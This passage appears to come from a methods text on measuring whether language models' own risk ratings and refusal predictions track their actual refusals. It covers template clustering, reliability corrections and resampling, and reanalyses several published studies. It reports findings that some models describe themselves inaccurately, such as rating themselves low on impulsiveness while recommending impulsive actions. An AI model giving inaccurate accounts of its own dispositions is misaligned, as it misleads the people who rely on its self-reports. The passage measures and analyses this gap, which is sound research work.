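The overall correlation of 0.5 depends on how the researcher wrote the list. If the templates covered a wider range of topics, so that 80 percent of the variance lay between templates, the correlation for the same model would be 0.68. If the templates were similar and the words in the blanks very different, so that only 20 percent of the variance lay between templates, it would be 0.32. Two teams could report these figures and appear to disagree about the model, even though the relationships between and within templates were the same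 in both studies.

The between-template correlation measures whether the model refuses the kinds of requests that it rates as risky. A correlation of 0.8 means that average risk ratings are a good guide to which templates draw refusals, so this is the figure to use when predicting from ratings how the model will treat a new topic. The within-template correlation measures, more narrowly, whether ratings and refusals respond to the same details of a request. If it is 0.2, a change that raises the risk rating, such as replacing "filing cabinet" with "phone", also raises the refusal probability only slightly more often than chance.

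Holding the template constant also helps to rule out other explanations, as a study by Son and colleagues illustrates. They asked whether a model is in a similar internal state when it refuses for lack of knowledge and when it refuses for safety. The two kinds of request shared templates, which could by themselves make the internal states similar. Son and colleagues concluded that shared templates didn't explain the similarity, because the harmless versions were even more similar to each other than the refused ones. But we would expect this result if shared templates explained much of the similarity.

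Their next step is more convincing because it cancels whatever the shared wording adds equally to both requests in a pair. They subtracted the internal state for each harmless request from the state for its refused counterpart. The average differences for the two kinds of refusal still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. In a correlation study, subtracting a template's average rating and average refusal rate from those of its requests likewise removes what the template adds equally to all of them.

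The two correlations also differ in precision. The within-template correlation uses 180 independent differences (200 requests minus 20 template averages), provided that the relationship is similar in every template. The between-template correlation uses only 20 points, however many requests each template has. These averages also differ slightly from the templates' long-run values, because with ten requests per template they retain a tenth of the within-template variance. In the example, the averages would correlate at about 0.75 instead of 0.80, with a confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.89.

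### Matching the reliability to the level

A correction for noise has to use reliabilities calculated at the same level as the correlation. In the invented study, a single refusal label has a reliability of 0.50, meaning half its variance is real and half is noise. For simplicity, suppose that half the real variance in both labels and ratings lies between templates. Comparing requests within a template removes that half but leaves all the noise, so the label's reliability falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50) = 0.33. The reliability of a single rating falls from 0.80 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67. Averaging over the ten requests in a template raises reliability because it reduces the noise variance to a tenth.

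If the true correlation is 0.70 both between and within templates, one rating and one label per request would give these results.

| Level | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of labels | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template averages | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| All requests | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Within templates | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

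Noise alone creates the gap between the correlations of 0.63 and 0.33. Without a correction, the ratings would seem to track refusals well across topics and poorly within them. Correcting the within-template correlation with the overall reliabilities would close only part of the gap, giving 0.33/√(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.52.

To estimate the within-template reliability, the researcher measures each request's distance from its template's average instead of from the whole list's average. The between-request mean square is then the sum of the squared distances, multiplied by the number of replicates and divided by 180 instead of 199. The within-request mean square stays the same.

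### Clustered standard errors

The design effect is useful for planning a study. For analyzing the results, Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists already used. They don't require equal template sizes or a separate estimate of the intraclass correlation. With n questions, the formula for an average score is

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of products

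The ordinary variance is the squared standard error for independent questions. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster, and each product is one question's distance from the overall average times the other's. If paired questions tend to fall on the same side of the average, most products are positive and the standard error grows. For a correlation, the researcher can use the contributions defined earlier instead of the distances.

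Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large as the ordinary ones on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which both ask several questions about each passage. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The MGSM ratio implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of 0.28, close to the figures in the invented study, although the MGSM errors are for average scores, not a correlation.

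*evalci* (2026) describes software that resamples whole clusters, citing Miller for the reason. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) simulated 500 survey respondents from short descriptions, but many descriptions were identical, so there were at most 120 distinct prompts. Clustering by prompt made the typical confidence interval 2.27 times wider. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from frontier AI developers and found that none reported the degree of dependence among related prompts or repeated responses.

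### Resampling whole templates

The bootstrap described earlier draws individual requests at random, which treats requests from the same template as independent. To keep each template's requests together, the researcher changes only the first step. Each round draws 20 templates with replacement from the original 20 and keeps all their requests, ratings and refusal labels.

Resampling at the highest level also accounts for variation at the levels below it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as a single unit. One of its tests has 5,200 responses but only eight units. In a study of refusals, a template drawn twice contributes all its responses twice, so the researcher doesn't need a separate adjustment for repeated responses.

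*SameFact* (2026) is a close example for a correlation study to follow. It resampled 43 template families 100,000 times, then repeated the analysis with the data divided into 51 narrower groups. It also left out each of the 43 families in turn. The main relationships held in all three checks. Leaving out one template at a time takes little work and reveals when a correlation depends on a single template, which a standard error can hide. In the invented study, one template that the model always refuses and rates at 9 or 10 could have a large effect on the correlation.

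Keeping one request per template would also make the requests independent, but it would leave only 20 of the 200 requests. The standard error would be about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all 200 after accounting for clustering.

### Mixed models with template effects

A mixed model can estimate two correlations between ratings and refusals at once, one across templates and one across the requests within them. It extends the hierarchical model from the discussion of noise by giving each template its own average rating and refusal probability, around which its requests vary. Because the model includes sampling noise separately, both estimates are already corrected for it.

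*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares mixed models with Miller's method for average scores. The two approaches give the same standard error if every pair of questions from the same cluster is equally correlated. If some clusters are much more uniform than others, the basic mixed model still uses one average correlation for all of them, while Miller's formula works directly from the data. A clear difference between the two standard errors is therefore a reason to look at the clusters individually.

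Mandujano Reyes also reports two mistakes that are easy to repeat. The first version of the analysis included an effect for each subject but none for each question. Because all six language models had answered the same questions, this ignored much of what their scores had in common and raised the standard error of a comparison from 0.0130 to 0.0157. In a simulation with weak clustering, the software estimated the variation between clusters as exactly zero, which looked like proof that the questions were independent. A researcher who gets a template variance of zero should check it against a clustered standard error before dropping the templates from the analysis.

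### When there are only a few templates

All three methods estimate the variation between templates from only the 20 templates in the study. With so few templates, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* (2026) cites the economists Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), who put the minimum at around 50 clusters. It says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time.

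The bootstrap has a similar weakness. Each round leaves out about seven of the 20 templates, so the result depends heavily on which unusual templates are drawn. Uncertainty in the intraclass correlation also affects planning. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated design effects for 12,032 exam questions from 14 subjects. For one comparison between two models, the estimate was 1.19, but resampling the subjects gave a range from 1.00 to 1.64.

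A simple improvement is to base the interval on a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of templates. This widens the interval for the corrected correlation in the invented study from 0.54–0.86 to 0.52–0.88. Another option is the wild cluster bootstrap, which applies to a regression of refusal rates on ratings. Each round keeps all the templates but randomly reverses the signs of all the residuals in some of them. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to practice, cites several works on this method. Neither method adds information about templates that nobody wrote, so the best remedy is to write more templates before collecting the data.

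Whether to cluster depends on the claim. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the decision should follow from how researchers chose the sample, and that correlation within groups isn't enough by itself to justify clustering. If the 20 templates stand for the many others the researcher could have written, they are replicates and clustering is necessary. The templates are fixed if the claim concerns only these 20, so the differences between them aren't sampling error. A study of XSTest could reasonably limit its claim to the ten types. But most studies make claims about how the model treats requests in general, which require clustering.

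### When the rating prompt varies too

When a study asks for ratings in several wordings, the ratings can be grouped by wording and by template. These groupings cross when the same set of wordings is used across many templates. The worst arrangement would be to use a different wording for each template. If the wording used for the lock requests produced high ratings, the researcher couldn't separate its effect from the effect of the subject. Using every wording for every request avoids this problem.

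Refusal tests can also have crossed designs. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) combined texts with different personas and paraphrased instructions. One of its tasks has 30,000 prompts, but these are ten variations each of 3,000 texts. SORRY-Bench applies the same 20 rewordings to all 440 requests. For each crossed factor, the researcher has to decide whether the conclusion should extend beyond the examples tested.

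If template and wording both matter, the researcher can cluster standard errors by both. This means adding the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by wording, then subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which would otherwise count twice. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) did this in a regression on answers to 116 survey questions, with up to 2,700 invented biographies per question. The large effects remained clear, but several small ones for race and age did not.

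Two-way clustering won't work with five wordings, because five is far too few to estimate how much wordings vary in general. A better approach is to calculate the correlation separately for each wording and report all five, each with an interval computed by resampling the templates. Alternatively, a mixed model can include the wordings as fixed effects. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) takes this approach to ratings by AI models, with the type and order of the rating prompt among its factors.

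If two wordings are tested on the same requests and the lock template lowers the correlation under both, its effect largely cancels in the difference. Inflating the standard error with a design effect, as one might for a single correlation, would therefore make the comparison look less precise than it is. For the same reason, *Who Gets Named* (2026) applied a design effect of 5.9 to its 2,400 answers when comparing groups of prompts, but not when comparing models, which had all answered the same 120 prompts. To compare two wordings, the researcher can resample the templates, calculate both correlations in each round and record the difference.

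### Near-duplicates without a declared template

Many lists of requests don't label which ones share a template. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many requests in AdvBench, one of the two collections Larsen used, differed only superficially. A researcher can look for such groups by measuring how much text each pair of requests shares.

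*FUSE* (2026) checked 200 requests about hazardous science for near-duplicates by comparing the overlapping eight-character strings in each pair, and grouped requests with a similarity of at least 0.80. All the near-duplicates came from one source, whose 66 requests formed 28 groups. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct requests, and *FUSE* concludes that intervals based on 200 are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

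This adjustment can be much too small, because the groups differ in size. The largest have 12, 9 and 7 requests, and a group of 12 counts 12 times as much in an average as a single request. With unequal groups, the m in the design effect is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of requests, here 2.43. If the requests in a group always behaved identically, the design effect would also be 2.43, so the 200 requests would count as 82 and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The published factor of 1.11 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.16.

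Text similarity also misses families that share a topic but few words. Two requests for passages from different novels may share little text and still get the same treatment from the model. Larsen removed near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.9, but the 112 requests for copyrighted text remained. One source of Larsen's list, *HarmBench* (2024), has separate categories for copyrighted books and song lyrics. Text similarity can also wrongly group requests that call for different responses, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person".

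No single similarity threshold will find all the right groups, so the researcher should try several groupings. These could be based on nearly identical text, a looser similarity threshold, and topic. If the standard error hardly changes, the choice of grouping doesn't matter much. If it keeps growing as the groups get broader, requests on the same topic are correlated even when their wording differs. The safest interval to report is then the one from the broadest grouping that still leaves a few dozen groups.

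## What published comparisons of model statements and refusals can support

Most published comparisons of models' statements with their behavior concern general tendencies, such as whether models that describe themselves as cautious behave cautiously. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closer to correlating ratings with refusals, because it collects a harm rating, a prediction and a refusal label for the same request. Its main results depend heavily on the number of responses per request, which was only three.

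### Four models predict their own refusals

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had an original wording and two paraphrases. The model first read the request as text to assess and, in one reply, predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then received the request itself in a fresh context. An automated judge labeled the response, and Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

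Three of the models have 900 pairs of predictions and responses each, which makes one response per wording and three for each of 300 requests. This total fits other published figures, since GPT-5.2 behaved the same way across all wordings for 75 percent of requests and Gondil lists the remaining 75 requests as boundary cases. Llama 3.1 405B has 1,070 pairs because some requests had extra wordings.

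The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct. The last row is calculated from the number of requests with mixed labels.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
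| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| Highest possible with one prediction per request | about 96 | about 96 | 92 | about 98 |

### How accurate a prediction can be

If a model refuses a request 70 percent of the time and knows this, its best yes-or-no prediction is "refuse", which will be right 70 percent of the time. Better self-knowledge can't raise that figure, because each response is partly random. In the invented study, a model that knew all its refusal probabilities exactly would predict only 82 percent of its responses correctly.

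Gondil acknowledges that variable behavior is harder to predict, but doesn't calculate how much it limits accuracy. When the three wordings of a request don't all get the same label, a model that makes the same prediction for all three gets at least one wrong. GPT-5.2 had 75 such requests, so predicting this way would produce at least 75 errors, and it made 100. The Claude models had between 32 and 38 such requests each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 39 errors, close to the minimum. Roughly two thirds of the accuracy gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 therefore comes from GPT-5.2's more variable refusals rather than from poorer predictions.

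On the mixed requests, both Claude models were right at least 75 percent of the time. A model that made the same prediction for every wording of a request could have been right at most 67 percent of the time. With about 100 responses per model, chance is unlikely to explain this difference in both models. They must have changed their predictions with the wording, often in the right direction, so some of the variation near the boundary is due to wording, and the models could partly predict it.

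Gondil also reports a sensitivity score from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two outcomes apart from a bias toward one answer:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant responses for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity was 2.40 for GPT-5.2 and between 3.25 and 3.51 for the other models, but Gondil reports only 0.5 to 2.1 near the boundary.

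Sensitivity would drop there even with perfect self-knowledge. If a model refuses each request in a group with probability one third, its predictions can't distinguish which responses will be refusals, so its sensitivity within that group is 0.

The most striking drop also starts from a score that can't measure how well GPT-5.2 detects refusals. Gondil reports that the model's sensitivity fell by 71 percent, from 1.78 for requests refused 0–20 percent of the time to 0.51 for those refused 20–40 percent. But with three responses per request, a refusal rate of 20 percent or less means no refusals, so there is no hit rate to calculate. Gondil's correction for extreme rates adds half a hit and one refusal to the counts, which sets the hit rate to 0.5. Because z(0.5) is 0, the score of roughly 1.8 depends only on the false alarm rate of about 3.6 percent.

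### Errors that variable behavior doesn't explain

Some errors do reflect poor self-knowledge. In 60 of its 63 errors, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse but then didn't. It was wrong on 9 percent of borderline requests. Gondil gives a refusal rate of only 0.3 percent for these requests, so always predicting compliance would have been almost perfect. Llama predicted refusal for nearly a third of the requests that it rarely or never refused.

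The definition of refusal matters even more. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting its own refusals fell from 88.9 to 56.8 percent, while Llama's hardly changed. Gondil asked the models whether they would refuse, but didn't tell them how to classify an answer that declines one part of a request and helps with another. A model could therefore foresee its response correctly and still have its prediction marked wrong.

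Gondil doesn't report a correlation between predictions and refusals, but the error counts and sensitivity scores imply one of about 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4. The shares of mixed requests also give a rough reliability for a single refusal label, about 0.65 for GPT-5.2 and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both correlations are close to the square roots of these reliabilities, 0.81 and 0.89, which are the highest correlations that a fixed prediction for each request could reach. These limits aren't strict, because the reliabilities treat differences in wording as noise, and the models saw the wording when they predicted. Still, label noise seems to account for much of the gap between these correlations and 1.

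### Why almost no requests fall in the middle

Gondil's three responses per request can give a refusal rate of only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Its finding that at most one request per model had a rate between 40 and 60 percent therefore does not show that models are rarely ambiguous about whether to refuse, as it concludes. If a model refused every request with probability one half, three quarters of the requests would have a measured rate of 33 or 67 percent, and the rest would have 0 or 100. In the invented study, about 13 percent of requests have a refusal probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but with three responses per request, none would have a measured rate in that range.

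Gondil describes one exception, a question about the chemical ratios in explosives, where the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 50 percent. A figure of exactly 50 percent requires an even number of responses, so this request probably had one response too many or too few.

Gondil may still be right that most requests have refusal rates near 0 or 100 percent. The share of requests with mixed labels is better evidence for this. It was 11 to 13 percent for the Claude models and 25 percent for GPT-5.2, and it would be 37.5 percent in the invented study. Larsen likewise found that most requests never changed label in 20 responses. Neither result rules out requests with intermediate refusal rates, and checking for them would take perhaps 20 responses to each request in a single wording.

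### What the correlation of 0.27 relates

The only correlation in Gondil's results that involves the harm ratings is 0.27, between the harm rating and whether the model's prediction was wrong. It doesn't relate the rating to refusal, so it isn't evidence that stated harm is a weak guide to behavior. If a model refused exactly the requests it rated 4 or 5 and predicted every refusal correctly, its ratings would closely match its refusals, but there would be no errors for the ratings to correlate with.

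The correlation with errors is positive partly because models make few mistakes about harmless requests. It also depends on how many requests the list has at each level of harm. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was 20.7 percent on requests Gondil classed as likely harmful, but it made no errors on requests it refused at least 80 percent of the time. Adding more clearly harmful requests would probably lower the correlation of 0.27 even if the model stayed the same.

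Gondil did not publish the correlation between harm ratings and refusals, but it may well be high. Refusal rates rose from 0.3 percent for borderline requests to 57 percent for likely harmful ones, though these harm levels are Gondil's and not the models' own ratings. The correlation would still need careful interpretation, because the model wrote its harm rating just after predicting whether it would refuse and may have chosen a rating to match the prediction.

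### Three studies of what models say and do

Other recent studies report much weaker links between statements and behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models rate how well statements about caution, verbosity and other traits described them. People then rated the models' answers to ordinary prompts for the same traits. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and compared their answers with the choices they made in moral dilemmas. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had models rate general pieces of advice and then advise users in scenarios written to test each piece.

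| Study | Data points in the comparison | Repeats of each statement | Behavior sampled | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25 models | 30 | 5 responses per model to each of 20 prompts | At least 0.965 for self-ratings, 0.31 to 0.62 for human ratings |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 16 values within each of 24 models | 5 wordings, once each | One choice in each of 3,000 dilemmas | None |
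| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 models, and statements within each model | Not stated | 20 responses to each of 2,357 scenarios | None |

Contreras provides the best test of whether noise could explain the weak link, because the study reports reliabilities for both of the measures it correlates. The trait closest to refusal is guardedness, which covers caution and declining requests. With the reliabilities reported for that trait, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.54. Contreras found −0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.16. Even the top of that interval rises only to 0.21 after correction for noise, so noise alone can't explain the absence of a strong positive correlation.

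For verbosity, by contrast, the observed correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction, so noise explains just over half of the shortfall from 1. But with only 25 models, the interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to very strong. The estimates for the other traits are near zero, as Contreras says, but the corrected intervals for boldness and responsiveness (how far a model adapts to the user) reach about 0.67.

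The guardedness result also depends on the prompts. Only four of the 20 gave the models much reason to be guarded, and on those four the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Contreras treats this as a hypothesis for later work. The prompts invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusal, so even a conclusive result wouldn't show whether self-ratings predict refusals.

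Contreras also tested the same candidate traits with questions that described a situation and offered four responses. The model rankings from the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The reliability of at least 0.965 applies only to the first format.

### Noise that doesn't show up as disagreement between runs

Mahajan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 and describe the rankings of values as highly stable. But the correlation between stated and observed rankings depended heavily on the answer options. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could also answer that two values were equal or that it depends, and the analysis excluded those answers.

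A plausible explanation is that the model answers arbitrarily when forced to choose between two equally important values. At temperature 0 that answer repeats on every run, so a correction based on test-retest reliability would change almost nothing. Comparing the rankings from the five wordings would be more informative, but the study only combines them.

With 16 values, a single correlation of 0.2 has a confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.6. The increase for Llama is more credible because correlations rose for most models.

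When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below. Noise could explain much of this drop. The study excluded a model only if more than 99 percent of its answers were neutral, and a model just under that limit would have its 16 values ranked from about 30 dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition.

Sampling more responses per scenario would hardly reduce the noise in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues. They wrote 16 scenarios for each statement and drew 20 responses to each scenario, or up to 320 responses per statement. But the models usually chose the same action in more than 90 percent of responses to a scenario, so the 320 responses contain little more information than 16. If a model takes the action that fits the statement in half the scenarios, its average has a standard error of about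 12 percentage points as an estimate of its general tendency. Noise of this size would weaken the correlation across statements within a model. However, the relationship was negative for several traits, and noise wouldn't often make a strong positive relationship negative.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also report that every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, while most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios that divided human raters. Random noise wouldn't shift averages like this, but the comparison assumes that a rating of 4 out of 7 corresponds to 50 percent of scenarios, and there is no reason why it should. If all models understated their impulsiveness by the same amount, their self-ratings could still rank them perfectly. They report that the rankings often disagree too, but give no correlation coefficient, so there is no figure to correct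 for noise.

### Correlations across models and across requests

A correlation across models measures whether models that describe themselves as more cautious refuse more often, while one across requests within a single model measures whether that model is more likely to refuse requests it rates as riskier. The two correlations can have opposite signs, just as correlations between templates and within templates can.

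Suppose model A gives three requests risk ratings of 2, 4 and 6 and refuses them 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time. Model B gives the same requests ratings of 4, 6 and 8 and refuses them 10, 40 and 70 percent of the time. Within each model, ratings and refusal rates correlate perfectly. But B gives higher ratings on average and refuses less often, so comparing the two models' averages would suggest that higher risk ratings go with fewer refusals.

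The correlation of −0.14 that Contreras found for guardedness is therefore compatible with a strong correlation across requests within each of the 25 models. Gondil's results also don't show that self-descriptions are a good way to compare models. Llama's sensitivity was as high as that of the Claude models, but it predicted refusals far more often than it refused, so comparing its predicted refusal rate with another model's would be misleading.

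Comparisons across models are uncertain mainly because there are only a few dozen models to compare, and many share a developer. Within one model, a researcher can add more requests, so the main source of uncertainty is noise in the ratings and refusal rates.

### Ratings of both benefit and risk

A limited search found no study that collects separate benefit and risk ratings from a model and correlates them with refusal rates measured over repeated responses, though one may exist. Gondil includes harm ratings and refusals but no benefit ratings, and the other three studies don't measure refusals of particular requests.

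Jordan varied benefit instead of asking models to rate it. In 88 pairs of prompts that differed only in who would benefit, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the versions that helped others as often as the self-serving ones. This suggests that benefit to others had little effect on refusals in that one model. Without ratings, however, we can't tell whether the model considered the versions that helped others more beneficial. If it didn't, we would expect equal refusal rates even if its refusals depended strongly on benefit.

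Jordan also asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse, which produced far fewer usable questions than generating them from a few examples. Jordan concludes that models are "poor witnesses to their own refusals". This is consistent with Gondil's high accuracies, because inventing a request that meets a condition is harder than assessing one already written. A study that correlates ratings with refusals only requires the model to assess requests.

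Gondil's data could provide a first estimate for the risk half of such a study, since each harm rating is already paired with a refusal label. But every response to a request used a different wording, so the data can't separate sampling noise from the effect of wording.
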